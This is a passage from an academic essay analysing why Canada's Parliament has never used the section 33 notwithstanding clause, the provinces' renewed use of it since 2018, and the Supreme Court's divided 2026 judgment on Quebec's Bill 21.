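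Manfredi and Kelly mainly objected that Hogg and Bushell treated any legislative action as dialogue. They argue that a legislature that repeals a provision because a court has condemned it is obeying the court, and they call the result "Charter ventriloquism". They re-examined the 36 Supreme Court decisions and counted only amendments to the offending provisions as genuine dialogue, which left 12 cases, or a third. In 7 others the legislature did nothing, and in another 5 it had changed the law before the Court ruled.

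Hogg and Bushell anticipated part of this criticism and answered that a dialogue may end in agreement. This is true, but a legislature could pass the same new statute because the court had persuaded it or because it had given up.

Manfredi and Kelly's own test for genuine dialogue does not solve the problem either. They count *Baron v. Canada* (1993) as dialogue. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a power to search for tax records because it gave judges no discretion to refuse a warrant, and Parliament amended the law to provide that discretion. It is hard to see how this amendment was less obedient than a repeal. Neither count shows whether members of Parliament agreed with the judges, so we have to look at individual cases.

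### What Parliament gave up

In *R. v. Big M Drug Mart* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down the Lord's Day Act, a federal law against Sunday trading, because its purpose was to compel people to observe the Christian Sabbath. Since the Court objected to the purpose itself, Parliament could not achieve the same end with a more carefully drafted law. Hogg and Bushell point out that an override could still have saved the Act. Parliament did nothing, and the next consolidation of federal statutes omitted the Act.

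This looks like agreement, or at least indifference. The federal government had argued in court that the Act also served the secular purpose of giving people a common day of rest. Ontario had a law with that purpose, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1986. If federal ministers had cared strongly about Sunday closing, they would probably have proposed a similar law.

Tobacco advertising mattered more to the government. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban, but indicated it would have accepted a ban on "lifestyle" advertising or on advertising aimed at children. Within two years Parliament passed a Tobacco Act that followed this advice. The Act barred companies from associating smoking with glamour or excitement, but let them give adults information about their brands, for example in publications whose readers were at least 85 per cent adults.

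Parliament had wanted a complete ban but settled for a partial one. The new law kept much of the old policy without an override, which fits the idea that governments prefer less drastic tools. But the Court may also have persuaded ministers that a complete ban went too far.

Prisoners' voting rights are a useful comparison because section 33 does not apply to them and Parliament could not use the override. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred all prisoners from voting, and Parliament then limited the ban to those serving sentences of two years or more. A Federal Court judge struck down the narrower ban in 1995, but Manfredi and Kelly note that an appeal court later restored it. The Supreme Court struck it down for good in 2002.

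As with tobacco, Parliament narrowed the law and was prepared to defend the new version in court. If the override strengthened its position, we might expect Parliament to have conceded less on tobacco, where the override was available. Two cases on such different subjects can't establish much, but they give no sign that having an override made Parliament bolder.

### The abortion bill

In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down the criminal restrictions on abortion, and several judges added that a less restrictive law might be valid. The government introduced one, Bill C-43. In Tushnet's account, it would have met the Court's requirements while still restricting access substantially. The Senate defeated the bill on a tied vote on 31 January 1991, and no government has introduced another abortion bill since.

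The episode is often cited as a failure to respond to the courts. It was not a failure to use the override, because Bill C-43 was meant to comply with the ruling and did not need it. To restore the old law, the government would have had to pass an override through the same two chambers. It did not have the votes, whatever politicians thought of section 33, and would probably have lost the support of members who accepted the ruling.

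Tushnet uses the bill to show that a ruling can stand because nobody can assemble a majority against it. Hogg and Bushell think judges are not to blame in such a case. In their view, the ruling forces legislators to reconsider an old law that has probably lost much of its original support, and slow progress on a new law is a normal consequence of democracy.

Both points are right, because after the ruling the supporters of the restrictions, rather than their opponents, needed a majority. This is a troubling form of judicial supremacy only if a majority would have voted to keep the old law. The tied vote on a milder bill suggests that it would not have. But some of the senators who opposed the bill may have thought it too lenient, so the vote is not conclusive.

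### O'Connor and Mills

Parliament disagreed with the Supreme Court most clearly over the private records of sexual assault complainants. In *R. v. O'Connor* (1995), prosecutors had charged a man with raping four women at a residential school decades earlier, and he demanded their counselling records. The Court decided in his favour by five votes to four, holding that an accused person was entitled to any records the prosecution already had. For records held by doctors or rape crisis counsellors, a trial judge would weigh the right to present a defence against the complainant's privacy. The four dissenting judges would have required the accused to show a much stronger need for those records.

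Parliament sided with the dissenters and passed a law that applied a two-stage test to all the records, including those the prosecution held. Judges had to consider the complainant's privacy and equality, and the public interest in encouraging victims to report assaults. The law also listed several allegations that could not, alone or together, establish that a record was relevant.

In *R. v. Mills* (1999) the Supreme Court upheld this law. The judges said that *O'Connor* had established a common-law rule, which judges make in the absence of a statute and a legislature may replace. Tushnet thinks the Court was saving face. He adds in a footnote that if the Court had described *O'Connor* fairly, the sequence from *O'Connor* to *Mills* would not be an example of judicial review, since legislatures replace common-law rules all the time.

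In *Sharpening the Dialogue Debate*, the Canadian legal scholar Kent Roach uses "second look" for cases in which a court judges a legislature's reply to an earlier decision. According to Tushnet, Roach believes the new law contradicted *O'Connor*. He would have preferred the Court to say so and invite Parliament to use section 33. The public would then have known that the two institutions disagreed about the rights of the accused, and Parliament would have had to defend its choice again after five years.

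Parliament rejected the majority's view in *O'Connor* and enacted something close to the minority's, so agreement with the Court cannot be the general explanation for why it has never used the override. Its response also fits poorly with comity, at least in Kavanagh's demanding version. A defender of comity could reply that Parliament respected the Court by leaving it free to judge the new law. But that duty is weaker than Kavanagh's, because a legislature could meet it while contesting every ruling it disliked.

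Deterrence is a better explanation. Like the legislature in the example about police searches, Parliament bet that the judges would give way. The Court upheld the law in *Mills*, so Parliament never had to decide whether the issue was worth an override. If the Court had struck the law down, we would know much more about what Parliament was prepared to do.

Hogg and Bushell's method would not have counted this episode, because *O'Connor* did not strike down a statute.

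### Extreme intoxication

Parliament made a similar bet over drunkenness as a defence. In *R. v. Daviault* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man accused of sexual assault could argue that he had been too drunk to control what he was doing. The next year Parliament removed that defence for violent crimes and added a preamble explaining why the law was constitutional. Manfredi and Kelly, who were sceptical of most supposed examples of dialogue, call this an excellent example of genuine dialogue.

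The Supreme Court did not rule on the new law until *R. v. Brown* (2022), when it unanimously struck it down. Within weeks Parliament passed a replacement. It made people criminally responsible if they had been negligent in becoming so intoxicated, one of the approaches the Court had suggested.

The dates help explain why governments might avoid section 33 even if it carried no stigma. An override would have needed renewing every five years, whereas the 1995 law lasted twenty-seven, although trial judges disagreed about its validity in the meantime. A government that expects the Supreme Court to take years to rule may do better to defy an earlier decision by ordinary statute than to use the override. The police search example left out this advantage because in it the court responds at once.

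In 2022 the government could have used the override to restore the 1995 law, and many voters would probably have approved. But the Court had already described a workable alternative, so we can't infer from the government's choice whether it felt bound by a norm against the override.

### Do federal officials consider it?

Research inside government is better suited to separating these explanations. Kavanagh reports some evidence that federal officials do not regard the override as a valid option, even when they know a law may face a Charter challenge. She cites a 2017 chapter by the political scientist Janet Hiebert and a 2023 book by Hiebert, Emmett Macfarlane and Anna Drake on how Parliament legislates under the Charter. The title of the 2017 chapter includes the warning that non-use "does not necessarily equate with abiding by judicial norms".

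This suggests that federal governments sometimes pass a law they know is vulnerable without invoking section 33, then defend it if someone sues. If respect for judges fully explained why they avoid the override, we would expect them to draft bills more cautiously. But Kavanagh's presumption mainly concerns existing rulings, so taking a risk on an unsettled question need not violate it.

Officials leave the override out of their planning, which is a sign of a taboo but could also result from long-standing deterrence. They have no reason to prepare an option that every cabinet has rejected, and after a few decades they may stop thinking of it. A taboo and a settled political calculation would look much the same inside a government department. They would differ when circumstances changed, because a government that had merely stopped calculating could start again.

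The best federal evidence for comity comes from advisory opinions. The Canadian government can ask the Supreme Court a legal question without waiting for a lawsuit, and the answer is technically only advice. Kavanagh notes that politicians have nevertheless complied with such opinions almost as a matter of course. This habit is consistent with a sense of obligation, though fear might also explain it, since a government that ignored the advice would probably lose the lawsuit that followed.

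### Promises to abandon the clause and to use it

During the 2006 election campaign, the Liberal prime minister, Paul Martin, said he would support a constitutional amendment to stop the federal government from invoking section 33, and he challenged the Conservative leader, Stephen Harper, to agree, according to the encyclopaedia article *Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms* (2022). Some people thought the change would need the consent of at least seven provinces with half the country's population. Others thought Parliament could act alone, because it would be limiting only its own powers.

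Martin lost the election, and his proposal went no further. Harper governed until 2015, for part of that time with majorities in both chambers. His government lost several important Charter cases, including one in 2013 that struck down laws on prostitution. It responded to that ruling with a new criminal law and never used the override. So the restraint was not limited to Liberal governments, which might have felt some loyalty to the Charter as their party's achievement.

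In April 2025 the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, a serious candidate for prime minister, promised to use the clause to reverse the effect of *R. v. Bissonnette* (2022). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges add together the periods a multiple murderer must serve before becoming eligible for parole, so that some offenders could never apply. Poilievre's override would have responded to one ruling and hurt only people for whom voters have little sympathy.

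Poilievre's promise to use the override is the closest the federal record comes to a test of a popular override. He evidently did not feel bound by a taboo, and he expected the promise to win votes. His party lost the election, but voters had many other things to consider, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the promise. Kavanagh also cites a 2017 newspaper column complaining that candidates for the Conservative leadership were careless with Charter rights, so the willingness to discuss a federal override may be older than Poilievre's campaign.

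The Liberal government that won in 2025 instead sought to limit the override in section 33. Its justice minister, Sean Fraser, asked the Supreme Court to declare limits on it in the case about Quebec's secularism law. Roman (2025), in *Ottawa is Playing a Game of Charter Chicken with the Provinces*, attacked this request as a backdoor amendment of the constitution. That government would now find it awkward to use the override itself. The two largest federal parties now disagree about whether Parliament should ever use it, and because one of them openly rejects the norm against using it, the norm may not survive a change of government.

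### Can a power die of disuse?

Lawyers use the word "desuetude" for the loss of a rule through long neglect. In Canada the usual example is the federal government's power to disallow provincial laws. The power remains in the constitution, but no government has used it since 1943, and most people would be astonished if one tried. Section 33 seemed to many observers to be going the same way. Adams and Bower (2023) cite a chapter by the constitutional scholar Richard Albert titled "The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause — And How to Revive It".

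The second half of that title implies that the clause has become politically unusable but still exists and can be revived. In his more general work, Albert argued that a constitutional provision falls into desuetude when politicians consciously leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. The federal override meets the first condition. Martin's promise partly met the second, but Poilievre's promise counts against it. By Albert's standard, then, the federal power has probably not fallen into desuetude.

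Vermeule's account of atrophy is less demanding, since it requires only that people have come to see the power as forbidden. Kavanagh argues that there was never a practice to decay. That is a good answer to scholars who want to revive one, but it is less convincing about the power itself, which politicians could come to regard as forbidden even if nobody had ever used it. In *Notwithstanding judicial benediction*, Sigalet (2022) also rejects her premise, counting the belief that the drafters intended rare use among the myths about section 33.

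Disuse is unlikely to change the law, whatever politicians believe. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that judges may recognise an unwritten constitutional convention but may not enforce it. A federal override in the correct form would therefore be valid even if forty years of disuse had created a convention against it. The provinces draw their override power from the same sentence of the Charter and have kept using that power, so a federal government that wanted to use the clause could copy their wording. Tushnet's thesis is about practice, though, so the survival of the legal power does not refute it.

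### How far non-use supports the thesis

Parliament has never used the section 33 override, which fairly strongly supports the claim that weak-form systems tend to operate near one of the poles. Everything Parliament has done in response to a Charter ruling could have happened under strong-form review. It has rewritten laws to satisfy judges, repealed some, failed to replace others, and occasionally passed a law that challenged an earlier decision. American legislatures do all of these things. Even in *Mills*, Parliament prevailed because the Court upheld its law.

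Even unused, the override may have led judges to soften some rulings, as in the police search example. Nobody can measure this effect from the outcomes, and the comparison between tobacco and prisoners' votes gives no sign of it. The research on officials also makes it less likely, because judges have little reason to fear a power that the government does not consider using.

Parliament's non-use of the override gives much less support to the claim that weak-form systems move toward either legislative or judicial supremacy. Parliament did not use the override in the 1980s and has not used it since, so federal practice did not shift away from an earlier balance. Quebec's early use may have damaged the clause's reputation, but the prime minister who accepted the clause had hoped from the beginning that nobody would use it. The federal cases clearly show only one of the mechanisms Tushnet describes,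 the difficulty of passing any law on a subject that divides the country.

Disuse has not made a federal override steadily harder to use. Martin campaigned in 2006 on giving up the power, but in 2025, after Parliament had left it unused for forty-three years, Poilievre led a major party's campaign that promised to use it. Two campaigns are not a trend, and no federal government has yet tested whether voters would accept an override.

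## The provinces' return to the override and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

The federal Parliament did not use section 33, but the provinces began using it again. Outside Quebec, provincial legislatures enacted only two laws with an override between 1982 and 2017, or about one every eighteen years. They enacted six between 2018 and 2025, or about one every sixteen months.

### Counting the overrides

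The table lists the main overrides that provinces enacted up to the end of 2025.

| Year | Province | Subject of the law | Timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Quebec | All pre-Charter statutes, then each new law until 1985 | Pre-emptive | The general override lapsed in 1987 |
| 1986 | Saskatchewan | Ordering government employees back to work | Pre-emptive, but a court had struck down a similar law | The Supreme Court upheld the similar law in 1987, so the province had not needed the override |
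| From 1986 | Quebec | Pensions, religious schooling, aid to farmers | Pre-emptive | The legislature renewed several; those on schooling ended in 2008 |
| 1988 | Quebec | French-only outdoor signs | Responsive | Lapsed in 1993, when a milder law replaced it |
| 2000 | Alberta | Marriage only between a man and a woman | Pre-emptive | Lapsed in 2005; the definition of marriage is a federal matter |
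| 2018 | Saskatchewan | Public funding for non-Catholic pupils in Catholic schools | Responsive | An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2020 |
| 2019 | Quebec | Religious symbols at work (Bill 21) | Pre-emptive | Renewed in 2024; the Supreme Court upheld most of it in 2026 |
| 2021 | Ontario | Limits on political advertising by outside groups | Responsive | Courts struck it down under section 3, finally in 2025 |
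| 2022 | Quebec | Wider duties to use French (Bill 96) | Pre-emptive | The first five-year term ends in 2027 |
| 2022 | Ontario | A strike by school support workers | Pre-emptive | The legislature repealed it after eleven days |
| 2023 | Saskatchewan | Parental consent for pupils' new names and pronouns | After an interim court order | The Supreme Court hears an appeal in March 2027 |
| 2025 | Quebec | A wider ban on religious symbols in schools | Pre-emptive | Extended Bill 21 to more school staff |
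| 2025 | Alberta | A strike by teachers | Pre-emptive | The teachers returned to work |
| 2025 | Alberta | Three laws on transgender people | After an interim court order against one of them | The override covers all three laws |

Kavanagh's total of 19, with 16 in Quebec, is hard to match to any such list because scholars have to decide what counts as one use. Quebec's 1982 act applied the clause to every statute then in force, which could count as one use or several hundred. Alberta's second act of 2025 protected three laws at once. Scholars may or may not count each renewal. Yukon, a territory rather than a province, put an override in a planning statute in 1982 but never brought the statute into force.

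Kavanagh's figure also seems to stop around 2021, since it covers "almost four decades". If so, the three uses she counts outside Quebec would be the first three in the table. Adding the five later ones would bring the total to 24, or to 26 if her figure for Quebec excludes the laws of 2022 and 2025.

All these counts omit bills that a government introduced and then dropped, such as Alberta's sterilisation bill of 1998. Ontario also proposed an override in September 2018, after a judge struck down its plan to shrink Toronto's city council in the middle of an election. An appeal court suspended that ruling nine days later, and the government dropped the bill. New Brunswick's government put an override in a bill on compulsory vaccination of schoolchildren and then removed it, and the legislature defeated the bill in 2020.

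Critics usually describe the recent overrides as pre-emptive, which is accurate for Quebec, but four of the six uses elsewhere since 2018 came after a court had ruled against the province. These provinces responded unusually early. In 2021 Ontario responded to a trial judge's ruling within a week, without waiting for an appeal. Saskatchewan in 2023 and Alberta in 2025 responded to interim orders, in which a judge decides only that a challenge is serious and that enforcing the law in the meantime would do more harm than suspending it. In those two provinces, no court had yet decided what the Charter required, so the legislatures had no such decision to consider.

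### Bill 21

The Coalition Avenir Québec, a nationalist party led by François Legault, won a majority in October 2018 after promising to restrict religious symbols in public jobs. It passed Bill 21 the following June after cutting debate short. The bill's override clause covers every Charter right that section 33 lets a legislature override, and a parallel clause covers Quebec's own Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms.

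Bill 21's use of the override was formally pre-emptive, but the Quebec government had some reason to expect trouble in court. In 2017 the previous Liberal government had passed a law, without an override, requiring people to uncover their faces when they gave or received public services. Judges suspended that requirement twice.

People who already held the listed jobs may keep wearing their symbols as long as they stay in the same post. A teacher who was working in a headscarf in 2019 could stay in her job, but she could not move to another school board or become a principal without removing it. New graduates had no such protection. The school board that led the lawsuit complained that the law stopped it from hiring qualified teachers during a shortage.

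The challenge took more than seven years. In December 2019 the Quebec Court of Appeal refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the law during the case. In April 2021 the trial judge, Marc-André Blanchard, criticised how broadly the province had used the clause but considered himself bound by *Ford*. As Torys recounts, he upheld most of the law but exempted members of the legislature and the English-language school system, whose rights section 33 cannot override. The Quebec Court of Appeal (2024) restored the law for the English schools on 29 February of that year. Within three months the legislature renewed the override for another five years.

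In October 2022, between the override and its renewal, voters re-elected Legault's party with a larger majority. Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on a Canadian public-law blog, lists that re-election among the ugly sides of the affair. The result is fair evidence that the override did the government no serious damage. It is harder to say whether voters approved of the override, because they were also judging the government's handling of the pandemic.

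### Ontario's eleven-day law

In the autumn of 2022 about 55,000 caretakers, classroom assistants, librarians and other school support workers in Ontario were negotiating a new contract. Many earned around $39,000 a year. Their union gave notice of a strike for Friday, 4 November. On Monday, 31 October, Doug Ford's Progressive Conservative government introduced Bill 28, which imposed a four-year contract with annual raises of 1.5 or 2.5 per cent and prohibited the strike. Workers who struck anyway faced fines of up to $4,000 a day. The bill invoked the override, and the legislature passed it on Thursday, 3 November.

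The override was pre-emptive, but the law was well settled. The Supreme Court had held in 2015 that the Charter protects a right to strike, and an Ontario judge had ruled in 2016 that the province violated teachers' rights when it imposed contracts on them in 2012. The government knew how a court would probably rule and wanted to prevent it from acting.

The workers walked out anyway. Many schools closed, and other unions began to plan a wider strike, including some construction unions that had endorsed Ford a few months earlier. On 7 November, Ford offered to withdraw the law if the workers went back, and they did. A week later the legislature repealed it and declared that it should be treated as never having been in force. The workers later ratified a contract with raises averaging about 3.6 per cent a year.

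Ontario's override failed because the people it hurt could close the schools, which put immediate pressure on parents and then on the government. The courts played no part. The teachers hurt by Bill 21 were few, and most Quebec voters liked the law. This difference matters for the idea that backlash keeps weak-form review in balance, because the political risk of using the override depends partly on how much trouble the losers can cause. That risk will tend to be lowest when the losers are a small and unpopular minority, who most need a court.

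What happened next in Ontario fits the theory of a middle path better than anything in the federal record. Three weeks after the strike, a judge struck down a different Ontario law, which capped public employees' raises at 1 per cent. The government appealed, lost again in February 2024, and repealed the cap instead of using the override. So within two years, the same government in the same field overrode a right and then accepted a ruling about it. We don't know whether the judges persuaded ministers. More likely, ministers had learned from the 2022 strike what an override on wages could lead to, which is how a corrective backlash is supposed to work.

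### Saskatchewan and Alberta

In August 2023 Saskatchewan told schools to get a parent's consent before using a new name or pronoun for a pupil under sixteen. UR Pride, a group supporting gender and sexual diversity, sued, and in September a judge suspended the policy until trial. The government recalled the legislature early, and in October the legislature enacted the policy in a statute that invoked the override.

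The group then asked for a declaration that the statute breached the Charter. On 11 August 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled that the override did not prevent the courts from issuing one (Langlois, *UR Pride case*, 2026). Saskatchewan appealed and asked the Supreme Court to hear its case together with the Bill 21 case, but the Court scheduled them a year apart.

Alberta used the clause twice in the last quarter of 2025. In October some 51,000 teachers were on strike after rejecting, by a wide margin, a raise of 12 per cent over four years. Danielle Smith's government passed a statute that imposed those terms, prohibited the strike and invoked the clause. Ontario had tried something very similar, but Alberta's teachers obeyed. Unions talked about a general strike, and some citizens began petitions to recall members of the governing party, but Smith's government, unlike Ford's, did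 not back down.

In December Alberta applied the clause to three laws it had passed a year earlier. They restrict puberty blockers and hormone treatment for people under sixteen, require parental consent for new names and pronouns at school, and keep transgender women and girls out of female amateur sports. A judge had suspended the medical restrictions in June. The government had defended the laws as reasonable limits on rights that would survive a challenge, but by using the clause it gave up the chance to prove that in court.

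The province had not used the clause since 2000, so using it twice within two months looks more like habit than caution. The government used it the second time before it could have learned whether the first override had done it lasting damage.

### What governments argued in 2026

Seven of the Supreme Court's nine judges heard the Bill 21 appeal over four days in March 2026. The transcripts run to 650 pages, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *English Montreal School Board, et al. v. Attorney General of Quebec*. Because the override blocked most Charter claims, the challengers looked for rules that section 33 doesn't reach. They relied on section 28 on equality of the sexes, section 23 on minority-language schools, section 3 on democratic rights, the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces, religious freedom statutes that predate Canada's founding in 1867, and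 what they called the architecture of the constitution. Medicine Hat News (2026) reported on the first day that the outcome could threaten national unity, with a Quebec election approaching and a referendum on independence at stake.

Ottawa intervened on section 33 itself, and its written argument, filed in September 2025, was mainly about renewal. It argued that the five-year limit would be pointless if a legislature could renew an override for so long that nobody could exercise the right any more. It also argued that an override that made a right permanently impossible to exercise in practice would amend the constitution without following the amending procedure, and that courts should be able to say when this had happened.

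The premiers of Alberta, Nova Scotia, Ontario, Quebec and Saskatchewan wrote to the prime minister asking him to withdraw the argument, which they said repudiated the bargain that produced the Charter. The Charter's text supports them to the extent that it sets no limit on renewals, and they could also point out that an election comes before each renewal.

The practical difficulty with Ottawa's argument is that somebody would have to decide when a series of temporary overrides had become permanent, and the text does not settle this. If Quebec renews in 2029, the override will have covered Bill 21 for fifteen years by the end of that term. A young woman who gave up teaching in 2019 will have lost her career long before then, and for her the damage is irreparable after the first term. But the next graduate could enter the profession on the day the override lapsed. A court that set the limit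 at fifteen years would in effect turn section 33 into a power to delay rulings, like the House of Lords' power to delay bills. That might be a good design, but it is not obviously the one the drafters chose.

Some challengers used extreme examples, asking what would stop a tyrant or a law that permitted slavery or summary execution. On the last day of the hearing, Chief Justice Wagner answered that the Court would not decide the appeal on "extremist or catastrophic" cases (Nardi, 2026, *'Extreme' hypothetical scenarios won't decide notwithstanding clause appeal, chief justice says*). The examples are a fair test of the claim that only form matters, but a limit that applied only to laws that extreme would not protect a Montreal teacher affected by the law under appeal.

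Governments also split over whether courts may declare a breach while an override is in force. HeadTopics' *Supreme Court Upholds Quebec's Bill 21 and Notwithstanding Clause Use*, an aggregated news report, says that Ottawa, Manitoba and British Columbia supported allowing such declarations and that Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan opposed it. The four opponents had all enacted overrides since 2018, and none of the three supporters had.

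### Four opinions from seven judges

The Court gave judgment on 27 November 2026, in four opinions totalling 955 paragraphs. Chief Justice Wagner wrote for himself and Justices Côté and Rowe. Justices Kasirer and Martin each wrote alone, and Justices Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin wrote together. No opinion had a majority, so the result on each question depends on counting votes across opinions.

| Question | Wagner, Côté, Rowe | Kasirer | Martin | Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin | Result |
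|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec meet the formal requirements? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 7–0 |
| Are there also limits of substance? | No | Yes | Left open | Yes | No majority, 3–3 |
| Does section 28 defeat the override? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, 4–3 |
| May courts declare a breach under an override? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 4–3 |
| Should the Court declare one here? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, 4–3 |
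| Is the face-covering rule for legislators invalid? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 7–0 |

Reports gave the vote as 7–0, 6–1 or 4–3, and each figure can be defended. The first two count the judges who found the override validly invoked. Torys counts all seven, while the summary by the Supreme Court of Canada's staff lists six and leaves out Martin. The sources seem to differ on what "validly" covers. Martin agreed that Quebec had used the correct form, but she would have struck down the main provisions because of section 28 and declined to say whether section 33 has substantive limits. The 4–3 figure is the vote on section 28, which was the closest the challengers came to defeating the law.

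Commentators also disagree about how the judges divided on substantive limits on the override. Double Aspect reports that a narrow majority rejected them, while Torys reports three judges against, three in favour and one undecided. On Torys's more detailed account, no majority accepted or rejected such limits, so *Ford*, which required only the correct form, remains the precedent for later courts.

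Wagner's group relied on *Ford* and saw no reason to add to it. Kasirer, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin favoured a ban on permanently impairing or extinguishing a right, which is close to what Ottawa had asked for. But all three accepted that Quebec had used its power validly in this case, so a seven-year-old law whose override had been renewed once did not breach even their limit. That limit would matter only for a later renewal or a harsher law, and they did not have the votes to make it binding.

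### Why no declaration came out of a majority for declarations

Four judges said that a court may declare a breach under an override, and the same four thought Bill 21 infringed Charter rights. But the Court did not issue a declaration.

Martin voted against a declaration because she would have struck down section 6 of Bill 21 (the ban on symbols) and section 8 (the rule on uncovered faces) on the basis of section 28. A court that strikes down a provision does not also need to declare that it breaches other rights, so she wrote that no declaration was necessary, though she would have issued one if she had not reached that conclusion about section 28. Her view on section 28 lost and the law stood, but her vote on the declaration did not change. Wagner's group also voted against a declaration, because they thought courts could not make one, so four judges in total voted against it.

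Scholars of collective decisions call this kind of result a doctrinal paradox. Each step of an argument can have majority support even when its conclusion does not, so voting on the steps can give a different answer from voting on the outcome. If the judges had first settled section 28 by majority and then voted on the remaining issues, Martin's alternative view would have produced a declaration by four votes to three.

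Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin agreed with Martin about section 28 but would still have made the declaration, writing that "the seriousness of the alleged breaches demands a response from this Court". Double Aspect calls Martin's choice puzzling. It is easier to understand if a judge's duty is to state the result she thinks the law requires, regardless of how her colleagues have voted. But as a result, the Court issued no formal statement that the law infringed rights, even though most of its members thought it did.

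The judges seriously disagreed about the power itself. The four reasoned that section 33 suspends the consequences of a breach without removing the right, so superior courts keep their ordinary authority to state the law. Kasirer added, according to the aggregated report, that a court's opinion is useful to the public when an override affects vulnerable minorities. Wagner's group objected that a ruling with no legal effect would draw judges into abstract or advisory decisions. That objection is weaker in Canada than it would be in many countries, because the Supreme Court regularly gives advisory opinions at the federal government's request. But governments choose those questions, whereas under the majority's view any affected person could obtain an opinion about a law that the legislature had deliberately protected.

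Wagner's own opinion shows how hard it is for a court to avoid expressing a view of a law. Wagner opens it by describing Bill 21 as consistent with Quebec's legitimate and historical wish for a secular state in "a free and democratic society". That phrase comes from section 1 of the Charter, which courts use to decide whether a limit on a right is justified. A reader could easily take the opening as a favourable view of the law, even though the judges thought they should not give one.

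The four votes on declarations may not bind lower courts. Hartery points to the Court's formal statement of the result, which lists Kasirer, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin as "dissenting in part" for wanting a declaration, and what dissenting judges say is ordinarily not law. He also thinks only Kasirer had to decide the question, because the other three would have struck the provisions down on other grounds. But four of the seven judges who heard the case plainly stated the same view, and Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal already takes that view. Lower courts will probably follow the four judges for now.

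The Saskatchewan appeal should settle the question. Martin left the Court on 30 November, and nine judges are due to sit. Six have already taken a position, three on each side, so whichever side gets two of the other three will have a majority.

### Section 28 and the rights an override cannot reach

Section 28 became the main issue because it guarantees Charter rights equally to male and female persons notwithstanding "anything in this Charter". If "anything" includes section 33, a legislature cannot use an override to give women less of a Charter right than men. Martin, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin read it that way and found that Bill 21 burdened Muslim women disproportionately.

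Macfarlane supports them with the drafting history. An early version of section 28 began "Notwithstanding anything in this Charter except section 33", and the matching draft of section 33 let legislatures override section 28 in cases of sex discrimination. Women's organisations lobbied against both passages, and the drafters removed them. This strongly suggests that the drafters meant to put section 28 out of the override's reach.

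Wagner acknowledged this history but read section 28 as a guide to interpreting other rights. He found no sign that the women's organisations wanted sex discrimination to rank above discrimination on the grounds of race or religion, and thought such a ranking would make the Charter incoherent. Macfarlane replies that section 33 itself divides rights into those a legislature can override and those it can't, so the Charter treats some rights unequally by design. Macfarlane's argument is stronger on the text. Wagner's concern about consequences still matters, because many laws affect men and women differently, and judges who accepted the three dissenters' reading would have had to decide how large a difference would defeat an override.

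The vote mattered for weak-form review because, if one more judge had joined the three, rulings on sex equality would have become final, and opponents of the laws on transgender youth would have had a new argument to try. Instead, the override's reach stayed close to what most people had assumed since 1982.

The challengers' other routes around section 33 mostly failed too. Two judges would have invalidated the law under section 23, the right to minority-language education, but four rejected the argument and Martin did not decide it. Only the section 3 argument succeeded. The Court held that the right to be eligible for a legislature includes the right to do the job if elected, so Quebec cannot require members to uncover their faces. The practical effect is small. A woman who wears a niqab may now sit in the legislature, but the law still bars her from teaching.

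Challengers in Ontario had already used section 3, which protects the right to vote, with success. In 2021 the province used the override to protect its limits on political advertising from free-expression claims. Opponents went back to court, argued that the limits undermined the right to vote, and won in the Supreme Court in March 2025 by five votes to four. A legislature that often uses the override should expect people to recast their claims under the rights it can't override. This gives judges back some influence, but only over laws that affect elections, minority-language schools or the other excluded rights.

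### Reactions

Supporters and critics of the provinces' use of section 33 both treated the judgment as a win for provincial power. Alberta's premier called it "a victory for provincial rights", and Calgary Dispatch's *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec's Bill 21* (2026) stressed what it meant for Alberta's recent laws. HeadTopics' *Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec Bill 21 but allows Charter declarations* quotes Quebec's new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon of the separatist Parti Québécois, as saying he had feared for "the social peace" if the Court had struck the law down. The National Council of Canadian Muslims spoke of a dark day, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA 2026) said it was deeply disappointed.

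Opinion about the declarations was mixed. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, which broadly supports the override, told the Western Standard that the judges got the decision "pretty much right" but had some objections to the part on declarations. The federal justice minister welcomed that part, saying Canadians are entitled to know when a law has unjustifiably infringed their rights. A lawyer for Quebec's teachers' unions called it a strong message. Lawyers interviewed for *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) expect it to encourage more challenges to laws that use the override.

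If they are right, overriding will become somewhat harder, because a government that now ends a lawsuit by invoking section 33 would instead have to defend its law with evidence. The Bill 21 case is a reason for some caution about this effect, since four Supreme Court judges concluded that the law infringes rights and the premier who has to decide about it still called the result a victory for secularism.

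### Sovereignty, correction or a Canadian declaration

The rise in overrides since 2018 and the Court's refusal to add requirements both point towards parliamentary sovereignty, and judicial supremacy clearly does not now hold in every field in the provinces. But overrides are still rare compared with the number of provincial laws and court rulings, and they are concentrated on a few subjects. Whether the provinces are closer to parliamentary sovereignty or judicial supremacy depends on the subject.

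On language, Quebec used the override in 1988, moved most of the way to the Court's position in 1993, and used the override again in 2022, so neither the province nor the Court has kept the last word. On religious dress, Quebec used it in 2019, renewed it in 2024 and widened the ban in 2025, while the courts changed only the rule for legislators. This looks like parliamentary sovereignty with a renewal vote every five years. On strikes, Ontario backed down and later accepted a ruling, and Alberta did neither. The laws on transgender youth are too recent to show a pattern, although both provinces that passed them used the override before any court had given a final ruling.

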